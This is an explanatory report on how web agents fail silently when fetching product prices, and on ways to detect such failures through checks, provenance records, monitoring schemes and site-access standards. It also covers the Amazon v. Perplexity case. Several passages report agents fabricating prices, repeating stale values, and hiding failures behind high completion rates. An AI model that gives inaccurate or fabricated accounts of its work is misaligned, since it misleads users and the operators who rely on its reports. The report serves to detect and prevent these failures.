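A warning alone made little difference. The agents often mentioned it and then reported the suspect number anyway. Allowing the agents to give no count helped much more, but between 0% and 59% of answers were still wrong, depending on the model. When the software made the decision, no model got more than 4% of answers wrong. SilentGuard had a similar effect on three newer commercial models from OpenAI, reducing wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

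SilentGuard rarely recovers the right answer when the database keeps giving a false count, but it does better when the agent can correct its request. In a test on nine public APIs, agents worked from documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Most of this gain came from the simplest check, comparing requests with the published parameter list, which on its own left 21.0% of answers wrong.

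The exact rules also miss some errors. On six new types of fault, SilentGuard reduced wrong results from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct results also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. The researchers also built an API whose false counts agreed with one another, and the full check caught at most 2.8% of these. An old copy of a web page poses a similar problem, because nothing in it contradicts the outdated price.

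These tests involved databases, and an ordinary product page has no counts to compare. But a fetch tool could use the same approach with simpler rules, such as withholding a page if the final address is the shop's homepage or if the page doesn't name the requested machine. The results suggest that withholding the page would work better than passing it to the model with a warning.

### A record of where the text came from

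A provenance record is a set of facts about the page behind an answer. For a web agent, five entries are useful:

| Entry | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Requested and final address | A redirect to a different page |
| Retrieval time | An old copy |
| Fetch outcome | A refusal, challenge page or empty frame, if the tool recognised it |
| Content hash | Whether the text is the same as in an earlier fetch |
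| Supporting passage | A value that does not appear on the page |

A content hash is a short code calculated from the text. Any change in the text almost certainly produces a different code, so software can compare two versions without storing both. But a new banner changes the hash of the whole page even if the price stays the same, so a hash of the product details alone is more useful.

The software that fetches the page should create the record, because the model could make up the retrieval time as easily as the price.

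Few services supply all the information needed to check an answer against what the agent retrieved. Anthropic's documentation shows the page's address and retrieval time, along with citations that include the supporting text and its position in the document. A developer can calculate a hash from the content. The sample response in Google's documentation contains no retrieval time.

Chen and colleagues found a retrieval time in the responses from Anthropic's service, but not in those from OpenAI, xAI or Google. They reached OpenAI and xAI through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many AI services, so those two companies' own interfaces may return more information.

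Anthropic's web fetch tool may not report when it retrieved a page. RubyDoc.info's *Anthropic::Models::WebFetchBlock*, a reference page for programmers who use Anthropic's service, lists the retrieval time as optional. If the time is missing, software should treat the page's age as unknown, not treat the page as new.

The retrieval time must also be the time for the text that the model read. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's service often returned a page's old content just after fetching the new version. An answer based on that old content would look current if it were dated by the latest request. Anthropic avoids this ambiguity by returning the retrieval time with the text.

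A supporting passage can show that "479 dollars" appears on the page, but not that the page is current. The passage also needs enough surrounding text to show whether 479 dollars is the present price, a former price or the price of another machine.

### Testing the three wrong prices

The table shows how each check would probably handle the three wrong answers on day 9. Nobody has tested these exact cases, so the entries are inferences from how the checks work.

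| Check | 489 dollars, invented | 459 dollars, from the homepage | 479 dollars, from the old copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status line | Probably caught, because the challenge page has no price | May be missed, because the homepage has a usable price | Missed |
| Monitor | Caught, because 489 is in no tool output | Missed by the code, but the drift check may catch it | Missed |
| Rules in the fetch tool | Caught if the tool requires the product's name | Caught if the tool compares addresses | Missed |
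| Provenance record | Caught, because there is no supporting passage | Caught by the final address | Caught only by the retrieval time |

With the old copy, the model would write OK because the page contains a price for the right machine. The Monitor would find 479 in the tool output and have nothing to recompute. A rule to request the page again wouldn't help either, because the shop would refuse the second request too and the tool would return the same copy.

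Most of the provenance record would look normal as well. The address is correct, the tool has labelled the response as content, and the passage gives a price of $479. The hash is the same as on day 8, as it would be if the live page had not changed. Only the retrieval time shows that the copy dates from day 6.

If the retrieval time is missing, the agent needs a second, live source. A price comparison site that fetched the shop's page that morning might show 499 dollars. A reseller's page would not confirm the shop's price, since the reseller may charge a different one. Agreement between two sources is also weak evidence if both use old copies. The most reliable second source may be the user, who can open the shop's page in an ordinary browser.

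### False alarms and cost

A check that runs on every answer can produce more false alarms than real ones. Dip and colleagues gave a language model the results of the extra queries and had it judge each count. It flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without one. If 50 of 1,000 lookups were faulty, a judge with these rates would flag about 41 of them and 132 of the 950 good ones, or roughly three false alarms for each fault it caught.

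SilentGuard's exact rules did better, and the agents answered 84.9% of the fault-free questions correctly with or without SilentGuard. However, the rules assume that the data doesn't change between queries. If a shop adds a machine during the check, the counts may no longer match.

The extra queries also take time. In runs with a fault, SilentGuard averaged 18.9 seconds, against 9.2 for an agent without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies charge for. It made no extra model calls. On a website with a rate limit, the additional requests could cause the site to refuse access.

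Whether withholding an answer is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong one does. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, no answer earns nothing and a wrong answer costs c points. For the faulty lookups in the main test, the average scores are:

- without a check: 0.164 − 0.740c
- with SilentGuard: 0.024 − 0.017c

SilentGuard scores higher if 0.723c is greater than 0.140, or c is above about 0.19. It is therefore better even if a wrong answer does only a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. On the six new faults, where SilentGuard withheld more correct results, the threshold rises to about 0.54.

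A limit on the age of stored copies can also reject correct answers. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a one-hour limit would have rejected 65% of Anthropic's answers about frequently changing homepages, including any that were still correct. At the rate of change assumed earlier, an 11-hour-old copy of the coffee machine's price would still be right about 80% of the time. The agent could report that price, say when the copy was made, and let the user decide whether it is recent enough.

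## Monitoring an agent that runs repeatedly

A check on a single answer can use only the evidence from that run. Comparing a series of runs can also reveal the day a site changed, a price that has stopped changing, or a source that has dropped out of the results. In the coffee machine example, the copy from day 6 passed almost every check because it was a genuine page with a genuine price. But if the shop usually changes a few prices every day, a week with no price changes is suspicious.

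### Wrapper verification

Programmers faced this problem long before language models. A wrapper is a program that extracts data from one site's pages, like the scraper that looks for an element named `price`. *Regression Testing for Wrapper Maintenance* (Kushmerick, 1999) defined wrapper verification as determining whether a wrapper is still correct.

Developers normally use regression tests to check that a program still works: they run it on the same input as before and look for differences in the output. A difference in a wrapper's output is weak evidence of failure, because the data on the page, such as a price, may really have changed. Kushmerick (2002), in *Gleaning answers from the web*, points out that a page's format and content can both change, and that a verifier has to tell these changes apart.

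Kushmerick's program, RAPTURE, therefore compares general properties of the data, such as the number of words, the average word length and the share of HTML characters. It learns the usual values from correct runs and estimates how probable the new output is. *Adaptive information extraction* (Kushmerick and Thomas, 2003) gives an example with three readings of the change in Microsoft's share price: +3.10, −0.61 and a piece of HTML for an advertising image. The first two differ but look alike, whereas the third suggests a broken wrapper. On 27 sites, RAPTURE performed substantially better than ordinary regression testing.

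Lerman, Minton and Knoblock (2011), in *Wrapper Maintenance*, a study first published in 2003, added patterns that describe how the values in a field usually begin. A street address, for instance, often begins with a number and a capitalised word. Their program counts how many new values match each pattern, adds numeric features similar to RAPTURE's, and compares everything with the last correct run:

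q = Σ (tᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ

Here tᵢ is the value of feature i in the new data and eᵢ is the value expected from the old data. A large q means the new data looks different from the old data.

In an invented example with only two features, a scraper collects the prices of 30 coffee machines. In the last correct run, 24 prices began with a dollar sign and a three-digit number, and 6 with a dollar sign and a two-digit number. A week later the counts are 22 and 8, so q = (22 − 24)²/24 + (8 − 6)²/6, or about 0.8. Then a redesign makes the scraper copy monthly instalments instead of full prices. The counts become 3 and 27, and q rises to about 92. At the strict significance level the researchers used (0.001), the limit for two features is 10.8, so only the redesign raises an alarm.

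Lerman and colleagues monitored 27 wrappers from May 1999 to March 2000, repeating the same queries every 7 to 10 days. Their program found 35 of the 37 changes in 438 comparisons and raised 13 false alarms, so 73% of its alarms were correct. Another program, RAPTURE, missed 17 changes on the same data when it used only the share of HTML, but the two programs' statistical tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

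Five of the false alarms came from web addresses with changing session codes, and five from long, overly specific patterns that the program had learned from too few examples. Others occurred because a search engine had updated its database, a reference site had changed "km2" to "sq km", and most prices on a stock site had fallen on the day the training data was collected but risen on the day of the test.

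With daily checks, a larger share of the program's alarms would be false, because a site has less time to change between checks. The program raised a false alarm in 13 of the 401 comparisons without a change (3.2%). If only 10 of 1,000 comparisons involved a change, the same rates would produce nine or ten true alarms and about 32 false ones.

### Combining several signals

McCann, AlShebli and colleagues (2005), in *Mapping Maintenance for Data Integration Systems*, tested a broader system, Maveric, on 114 sources such as airfare sites and online bookshops. Maveric uses four kinds of small checks, called sensors:

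- Value sensors compare properties such as the average length of a price.
- Trend sensors look at how much those properties have changed since the last visit.
- Layout sensors check whether the fields still appear in the same order on the page.
- Constraint sensors apply rules such as "a house is no larger than its plot".

Each sensor gives a score between 0 and 1, and Maveric raises an alarm if the weighted average exceeds a threshold. All weights start at 1. Whenever the combined verdict on a training example is wrong, Maveric halves the weight of every sensor that was also wrong. The training examples include artificial changes, such as "$185,000" rewritten as "$185K".

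In three of the six subject areas, volunteers redesigned the page templates. In those areas, 45% to 52% of the alarms from Lerman and colleagues' program were correct, compared with 71% to 92% for two basic versions of Maveric. Maveric found slightly fewer of the changes (82% to 90%, compared with 89% to 94%). The researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave each system its best result, so an operator who has to choose a threshold in advance would probably get worse results.

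The variety of sensors mattered more to Maveric's accuracy than the number of queries. Accuracy varied by at most about 5% when Maveric ran fewer queries, but it fell by 10% to 19% when Maveric used only a fifth of the sensor types.

Maveric also missed some errors. One inventory site swapped the order date and the shipping date, which had the same format. The wrapper then read each date as the other, and Maveric raised no alarm. A rule that the shipping date can't come before the order date could have caught this.

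### Automatic repairs

Lerman and colleagues also built a program that repairs a broken wrapper. It uses the learned patterns to find possible values on the redesigned page and groups them by position. It then picks the group that shares the most values with the old data and learns new extraction rules from it.

Across ten sources, the repaired wrappers had an average precision of 90% and found 80% of the values they should have. But on a stock site, the repair program sometimes chose the opening price or the day's highest price instead of the current one. On a weather site, it confused the current temperature with the day's high or low.

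A bad repair to a scraper can replace an obvious failure with a plausible wrong number. If the coffee shop's new page shows the old price of $479 crossed out beside the new price of $499, a program that looks for familiar values may well choose $479. An operator should compare a repaired scraper's first results with the live page before using them.

A web agent in effect makes this kind of repair on every run, because it searches for the price again each time. It usually doesn't record that the layout has changed.

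The older methods also need to be adapted somewhat for language models. A broken wrapper often produces blanks or fragments of HTML, but a model can write a correctly formatted price regardless of what it has read. All three wrong prices on day 9 consist of a dollar sign and a three-digit number, so a format check on the answer would miss them. These comparisons probably work better on the text that the tool passes to the model, where a challenge page or an empty frame still looks unusual.

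### A monitoring scheme

In a larger invented example, a company's agent checks 200 coffee machines every morning, ten at each of 20 shops. The proposed scheme below combines seven signals. Its thresholds are only illustrative, and the last column shows how much each part has been tested.

| Signal | Alarm rule | A failure it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch outcomes per site | Four of a shop's ten pages fail, or the agent fetches none | An old copy labelled as content | Zhang tested labels on single pages; the rule is untested |
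| Canary pages | Any wrong answer | A block at one of the shops | Untested |
| Lag probe | The delay exceeds the task's limit twice in a row | An older copy of another page | Chen and colleagues used counters for research; untested as an alarm |
| Value ranges and rates of change | A price leaves its usual range or moves by more than 25% in a day | A plausible wrong price | McCann and colleagues tested similar checks on wrappers; these limits are untested |
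| Content hashes | None of a shop's pages changes for two days, or different products share a hash | An old price beside a new banner, if the hash covers the whole page | Untested |
| Second source | The two prices differ by more than 1% | Two sources with the same old price | McCann and colleagues tested other sources for training sensors and filtering alarms; this rule is untested |
| Human review | Any error in the sample | An error outside the sample | The arithmetic is standard; the routine is untested |

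### Fetch outcomes for each site

The company should count outcomes separately for each shop. If the agent normally gets content from 192 of the 200 pages and one shop starts blocking it, the total falls to about 182. That drop could be mistaken for normal variation, but the count for that shop would have fallen from about ten to zero.

The threshold determines how many false alarms the company gets. If 4% of fetches fail at random, the chance that at least three of a shop's ten pages fail on one morning is about 0.6%. With 20 shops, that means a false alarm roughly every eight days. A threshold of four reduces this to one every 16 weeks, but the company may take longer to detect a shop that blocks agents on only some of its pages.

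The monitor should count fetches against a list of expected pages. If the agent finds pages through a search and a shop disappears from the results, the log will contain no failed fetch for that shop, and the agent may report a reseller's price instead. An expected page with zero fetches should therefore raise an alarm too.

### Canary pages

A canary page is a test page whose correct content the operator knows. The company could publish an imitation product page with a random code in place of the price, and change the code every night without changing the address. If the agent reports yesterday's code, it has read an old copy. If it reports a code that has never been on the page, it has made one up.

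A second canary page should always return a challenge with status 200. The only correct answer is that the price was unavailable, so any reported price should raise an alarm. The company needs both pages, because an agent that always reports failure would pass this test alone. The agent should read them with its normal tool and prompt, since a special instruction to report failures could change the result.

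The canary pages don't have the shops' bot defences, so they can work even when a shop blocks the agent. Checking a fixed fact on a shop's own site, such as the width of a discontinued machine, only partly solves this, because the agent could get the right answer from an old copy of the page, or the model might know it from training.

### Lag probes

Chen and colleagues used public counters to measure how far behind an AI service's answers were, and an operator can run a similar probe. The operator publishes a page that shows a new random code every minute, and keeps a private list of the codes and their times. If the agent reads the page at 8:00 and returns the code from 21:00 the previous evening, its copy is 11 hours old.

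Random codes are safer than a clock because a model can guess the time, as Google's model apparently did with the earthquake feed.

The probe should run as often as the real task. A service may return its saved copy of a page and then fetch a new one for the next request, so a probe every ten minutes could show a short delay while the daily price check receives day-old pages. Even a well-timed probe shows only how the service treats the page being probed.

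### Prices and hashes that reveal a pattern

A range check would flag a monthly instalment of 42 dollars, but 459, 479 and 489 dollars are all believable prices for the machine. Comparing prices across products can help. If ten different machines at one shop all cost 459 dollars on the same morning, the agent has probably read the homepage's offer ten times. Identical content hashes for those ten addresses would point to the same error.

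Hashes can also reveal content that has stopped changing. If a price changes every two days on average, at random times, the chance that it stays the same for t days is exp(−t/2), or about 0.7% for ten days. On an average morning, one or two of the company's 200 prices would have gone unchanged for that long by chance, so an alarm on individual prices would be slow and often false.

Checking a shop's ten machines together works better. The chance that none of the ten prices changes in t days is exp(−10t/2), which is about 1 in 22,000 for two days. The company could therefore detect a completely frozen set of pages within two days if it hashed only the product details.

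This calculation assumes that the prices change independently. A shop that updates all its prices on Mondays will leave them unchanged for the rest of the week, so the company should first learn from correct runs when each shop usually changes its prices. The alarm also misses a service that replaces a few old copies each day and keeps the others.

### A second source

The company could compare the agent's prices with a product feed from the shop, or with prices that someone reads in an ordinary browser. Maveric used data from other sources to help train its sensors, but during monitoring it checked new values against other sources only after the sensors had raised an alarm. It compared a suspicious value with known formats, other sites' data and search results, and cancelled the alarm if the value looked valid. This reduces false alarms, but errors that raise no alarm are never checked.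 The check also tests whether a value looks like a price, which doesn't establish that it is the right price.

Comparing a few randomly chosen answers every day would cover some of the errors that raise no other alarm.

### Finding the cause

The signals are more useful together, because their pattern can indicate where a fault began. These interpretations are inferences:

| What happens on the same day | Probable cause |
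|---|---|
| One shop's pages fail, but the canary pages pass | The shop's layout or access rules |
| Several shops' pages fail, but the canary pages pass | A shared bot-defence provider, or the agent's network address |
| The shops' pages and the canary pages fail | The agent's model, prompt or fetch tool |
| Pages arrive normally, but the lag grows | The service's stored copies |

To confirm the cause, the company needs to save the model version, prompt, tool version and network location with every run. Otherwise, if a model update happens on the same day as a redesign, the company could blame the shop for a failure that the update caused.

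### How many answers to review

Some errors trigger none of these alarms, so a person should compare a sample of answers with the live pages. If each answer has a probability p of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that n answers are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see at least one error with 95% probability, the reviewer has to make this chance no larger than 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

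The reviewer needs to check 59 answers if the error rate is 5%, and 299 if it is 1%. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a quick approximation. If all 59 answers are correct, the error rate is probably below 5%, but it may not be zero.

A blocked site breaks the assumption that errors are independent, because all its pages tend to fail together. If the agent gives wrong prices for all ten machines at one shop, 5% of the company's 200 answers are wrong. A reviewer who checks every machine at six shops looks at 60 answers but has only a 30% chance of including the blocked shop. Checking 59 answers chosen at random from all 200 gives about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the errors.

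Checking one answer per shop is even more efficient, because it takes only 20 checks and is certain to find a shop whose prices are all wrong. If only three of a shop's ten prices are wrong, checking one at random each morning has a 30% chance of finding the problem on any given day and about a 92% chance (1 − 0.7⁷) within a week.

Someone who tracks a single coffee machine would need 59 mornings to collect the smaller sample, and every result would depend on the same shop. If the shop blocks the agent on day 60, the clean record is no evidence that later answers are correct.

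### Why completion rates mislead

The completion rate, the share of runs that end with an answer, is easy to calculate but can be higher when an agent hides its failures. If a shop blocks ten of the company's 200 pages, an agent that reports ten failures has a completion rate of 95%, while one that repeats old prices for those pages has a rate of 100%. A prompt that encourages an agent to report failures can also lower the rate, and a developer who watches only this number may remove the prompt.

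In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment with broken tools, 62.9% of the runs with a fault ended in a correct or fabricated answer. More than a quarter of those answers were fabricated but would have counted as successes in a completion rate.

The agent's own report is not a reliable substitute, because an agent can read an undated old copy, or overlook a banner as DeepSeek-R1 did in the BBC test, and still report success.

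Reported failures are still worth tracking, especially when they stop. If the agent reports that a shop blocked it on Monday and Tuesday but gives a price on Wednesday, the shop may have let it back in, or the agent may have switched to a reseller or an old copy of the page. The company should check Wednesday's final addresses and retrieval times.

The company can judge the agents more fairly by using the reviewed sample to estimate how many answers are correct, how many are wrong and how many are honest failures. The true figures for the first agent above are 190 correct answers and ten honest failures. The second agent also has 190 correct answers, but its other ten are old prices, which are wrong wherever the price has since changed.

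## What an agent can do when a site refuses it

When the coffee shop's site returns a challenge page on day 9, the agent's next step should depend on why the product page didn't arrive. A technical fault, such as an overloaded server or a script that the agent's tool doesn't run, blocks a page that the site would otherwise serve. In a refusal, the site keeps the agent out, either because its owner chose to or because of a default setting. The agent can try to fix a fault itself, but after a refusal it needs the owner's permission or another way to help the user.

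The response doesn't always show whether the site has refused the agent or has a fault. A 503 usually means that a server is overloaded, but some bot defences also send it. A block can also be accidental, like the checks at Walmart that interrupted a permitted shopping assistant. An agent can't distinguish an accidental block from a deliberate one, so it should treat both as refusals. Its developer can then report an accidental block to the site's owner.

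### The options in order

The simplest option is to wait and try once more, which suits a timeout, a 503 or a 429. Some servers send a Retry-After header that gives the time to wait. One retry adds only a short delay, but repeated retries add load to an overloaded server and may look like abuse. If 1,000 agents fail at the same moment and all retry exactly one minute later, the server gets 1,000 requests at once, but adding a random delay of up to a minute to each retry spreads them out to about 17 a second. Chen and colleagues found that some commercial AI services repeat a stored error for hours, so a retry through one of them may never reach the site.

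If the response is an empty frame, the tool can render the page in a real browser, which helps when the content is missing because a script hasn't run. By Zhang's medians, rendering takes about twelve times as long as a static fetch, and some frames stay empty. If a site refuses the agent and the developer switches to a browser to make the agent look like a person, the developer is evading the site owner's decision.

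An official API or a licensed data feed comes with the owner's permission and doesn't break when the site's layout changes. The developer usually has to register, accept terms and perhaps pay, so an agent can rarely arrange this during a task. A feed can also lag behind the website, and Dip and colleagues showed that an API can return wrong results without reporting an error.

Another source, such as the reseller, may do if the question allows it and the agent names the source.

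Using a dated copy of the page takes no extra work if the tool already has one. But the date can get lost, for instance when a program copies only a number from the page into a spreadsheet. A copy of unknown age is not safe to use in place of the live page.

The agent can also hand control to the user. Cloudflare's *Browser Run* (2026) describes a service that lets a person open a live view of the agent's browser, deal with the obstacle and let the agent continue. In one demonstration, an agent compares orange lava lamps on Amazon and hands over control when the purchase requires a sign-in. At launch in April 2026, the person had to notice the problem and step in, and Cloudflare was still working on a way for the agent to ask for help.

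Handing over to the user takes their time and doesn't settle whether the agent is allowed to continue. Solving a CAPTCHA shows that a person is present, but the site may still prohibit agents. It is safer for the user to read the price in an ordinary browser and give it to the agent.

To help decide whether to pay for a feed, a developer can compare its price with the cost of checking the pages by hand. Suppose a shop blocks a company that tracks 200 coffee machines, and an employee opens the shop's ten product pages every morning, spending two minutes on each. That takes 20 minutes a day, or about 122 hours a year. At 30 dollars an hour, it costs about 3,650 dollars, so a feed for 2,000 dollars a year would be cheaper. For someone who tracks a single machine, checking by hand would cost about 365 dollars a year, so the feed isn't worth buying.

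The last option is to stop and report the failure, including the site, the time and what the site returned. A scheduled agent should also stop requesting the page every hour, since sites rarely lift a refusal that quickly.

### Choosing by fetch outcome

The table applies this reasoning to common fetch outcomes. It is a proposal, not a tested policy.

| Fetch outcome | Fault or refusal | First step | If that fails |
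|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout or 503 | Usually a fault | Wait and retry once | Dated copy or honest failure |
| 429 | Refusal of the request rate | Wait, then send fewer requests | Official API or feed |
| Empty frame | Fault | Render the page | Hand over to the user |
| 404, or the homepage instead of the product | Usually a moved or deleted page | Look for the new address on the site | Report that the page is missing |
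| 403 or block page | Refusal | Official API or feed | Another source, named as such |
| Challenge page | Refusal until the visitor passes a test | Hand over to the user | Dated copy or honest failure |
| Login page | Refusal without an account | Ask the user to sign in | Honest failure |

The software that runs the tools can limit how the agent responds to a refusal, for example by allowing one retry after a 503 and none after a 403. Suppose the agent runs on day 9 while the user is asleep, and the shop's site returns a bot check. The agent would report the bot check and say that the price on day 6 was 479 dollars. Both statements would be true, even though the price has since risen to 499 dollars.

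### How Web Bot Auth works

A site that wants to admit a particular agent needs a way to recognise it. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) consider user agent names and network addresses too unreliable for this. A secret password for each site would work for a few partners but not for the whole web.

Their proposal, Web Bot Auth, uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key creates signatures and stays secret. The public key can check a signature but can't create one. A visit works as follows:

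1. The agent's operator publishes its public key at a web address.
2. For each request, the agent signs at least the site's domain or the full address of the page, together with a creation time and an expiry time.
3. It sends the signature in the request's headers, along with the address of the public key.
4. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare that sits in front of it, looks up the key and verifies the signature.
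5. The site applies its own policy, which may be to allow the agent, limit it or block it.

If the coffee shop used this system, it could admit agents whose keys are on a list of approved addresses and keep challenging everyone else. Approved agents would then no longer depend on a bot score of 0.6 or 0.7.

A valid signature shows that the signed parts of the request came from someone who holds a key published at a certain address. If the key is in the standard location on a domain, the domain's operator vouches for it. But Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the site has authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon one address and set up another.

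AWS's *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth* illustrates the first limit. AWS rents out browsers for agents and can sign their requests to confirm that they come from its browser service. Many customers use that service, so the coffee shop couldn't tell from the signature alone which of them wants the price.

Someone who intercepts a signed request can also reuse its signature. If the signature covers only the shop's domain, it works for every page on that domain until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Agents can reduce the risk by also signing the page's path.

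The signature covers the agent's request, not the site's response, so a verified agent can still receive an empty frame or an old price and give a wrong answer.

### The state of the standard

The IETF set up a working group for Web Bot Auth in October 2025. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group was due to submit a finished authentication specification for approval as a standard by the end of April 2026. It missed that date and adopted Meunier and Major's draft as its own on 1 September, as the document history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows. The protocol is therefore still a draft and may change. AWS's documentation links to a version that has since been replaced.

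The group has also discussed a competing proposal. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic and enforce rate limits without tying a request to a specific sender. This would better protect the privacy of agents' operators, but it would be less useful to a shop that wants to know which company's agent is visiting.

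Several large companies already support signatures. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. AWS offers signing as a preview that customers must switch on, and says the bot-defence companies Cloudflare, Akamai, HUMAN Security and DataDome can verify its signatures. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, reports that Google began signing requests from its crawlers in June 2026 and that OpenAI signs those from its ChatGPT agent. These companies have products to sell, and their announcements don't show how many sites admit signed agents they would otherwise block. AWS warns that site owners may still block them.

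### Interfaces that sites publish for agents

Some sites that admit agents also give them their own tools. WebMCP, a browser interface from Google's Chrome team, lets a page list actions that an agent can call directly. In Cloudflare's example, a travel site offers a `search_flights` tool that takes an origin, a destination and a date. The agent no longer has to find the right boxes in a screenshot, so a redesign is less likely to make it fail.

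The coffee shop could offer a similar tool that takes a product number and returns a price. But the agent would have to load the page to discover the tool, so a challenge page would hide it.

WebMCP is available in Chromium from version 146. In April 2026, Cloudflare offered it only on experimental browsers that ran a test version of Chrome, and published no count of the sites that use it. An agent therefore can't expect to find WebMCP tools on an ordinary shop's page.

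Commerce protocols do the same for buying by setting out how an agent passes an order to a shop and when the customer has to approve it. Engadget describes checkout tools from Shopify, whose software runs many online shops. Compatible agents can use these tools to fill in the details and submit an order once the customer has confirmed it. If the payment needs extra authentication, the customer takes over. Shopify's size gives the tools a large potential reach, but doesn't show how many customers have bought anything through an agent.

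### Amazon v. Perplexity

A customer may want to use an agent on a site that refuses it. The main court case over this so far concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. In October 2025 Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop, accusing it of refusing to operate transparently and of entering Amazon's shop covertly (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November.

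Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that prohibits unauthorised access to protected computers, and on a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the ban about a week later, before it took effect.

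On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the reasoning:

1. Comet runs on the customer's own computer, and only the browser contacts Amazon's servers.
2. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions, but those servers never communicate with Amazon's.
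3. The customer is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool.
4. The law also carries criminal penalties, so courts should resolve doubts about its meaning against liability. A broader reading could make customers themselves criminally liable.

The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in the hacking law and to the way Comet's assistant works with Amazon. It did not rule on claims under other law, such as contract and tort. An agent that runs on a rented server contacts websites directly, so the second step wouldn't apply to it. The coffee machine agent may be one of these, although it reads a public page and the Amazon case concerns password-protected accounts.

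Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

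On 1 December the judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended complaint but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case continues in the lower court, which has not issued a final judgment on whether Perplexity may operate the assistant on Amazon's site.

### Whose permission counts

Amazon mainly argues that a company which offers to buy things from another business should do so openly and accept a refusal. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which need to respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. Constantin also cites Amazon's complaint that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show customers products without regard to their shopping history. If a customer then buys the wrong thing, the shop may have to handle the return.

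Perplexity argues that its assistant is the customer's own tool, and that customers may choose what software they use to shop. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports the company's suggestion that Amazon's real objection is that agents don't look at advertisements. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the Ninth Circuit that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* explains that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the hacking law.

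The comparison with delivery apps works only if the agent is a separate business that deals with the shop. If the agent is more like a browser, the customer deals with the shop. The Ninth Circuit treated the agent as more like a browser, but only under the hacking law.

Both companies also have money at stake. Amazon sells advertising and has its own assistant, Rufus, as well as Buy For Me, which buys products from other brands. Perplexity wants people to use its browser. These interests help explain their positions but don't show that either argument is wrong.

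Security is a harder point. Perplexity says passwords stay on the customer's device, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). But the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, and a screenshot of an account page could include an address or past orders. A customer can accept that risk for their own data, but Amazon still has a reason to care because it has to deal with any misuse of the account.

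Whether an agent should identify itself is easier to settle than whether it needs a shop's permission. An agent can use Web Bot Auth to identify itself without conceding that the shop is entitled to refuse it. The customer may lose out, though, because an agent that identifies itself is also easier to block. The August ruling doesn't prevent such blocks, and Amazon started blocking Muse less than seven weeks after it.

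### Paid licences and shared passwords

Yelp has reasons to require a paid licence from agents. It has to attract reviewers of local businesses and remove fake reviews, and an agent that summarises the reviews brings it little advertising income. For users, however, the same reviews are free on the site, and the fee buys only the convenience of not reading them. A licence also favours large AI companies over small developers, who may have to send their users to the website instead.

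Banks have a stronger case, because an error can cost a customer money. According to Engadget, JPMorgan Chase's finance chief has called shared passwords insecure and warned that customers who hand them over could be responsible if an agent does something they didn't want. Customers can reply that the account is theirs and that they need help with it, especially if they find the bank's website hard to use.

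Storing the password securely, as Meta says Muse does, reduces the risk of a leak, but the agent can still do everything in the account that the password allows. A connection provided by the bank could limit an agent to reading the balance and let the customer withdraw access at any time. If a bank offers no such connection, the agent can prepare the details of a transfer and let the customer log in and send it.
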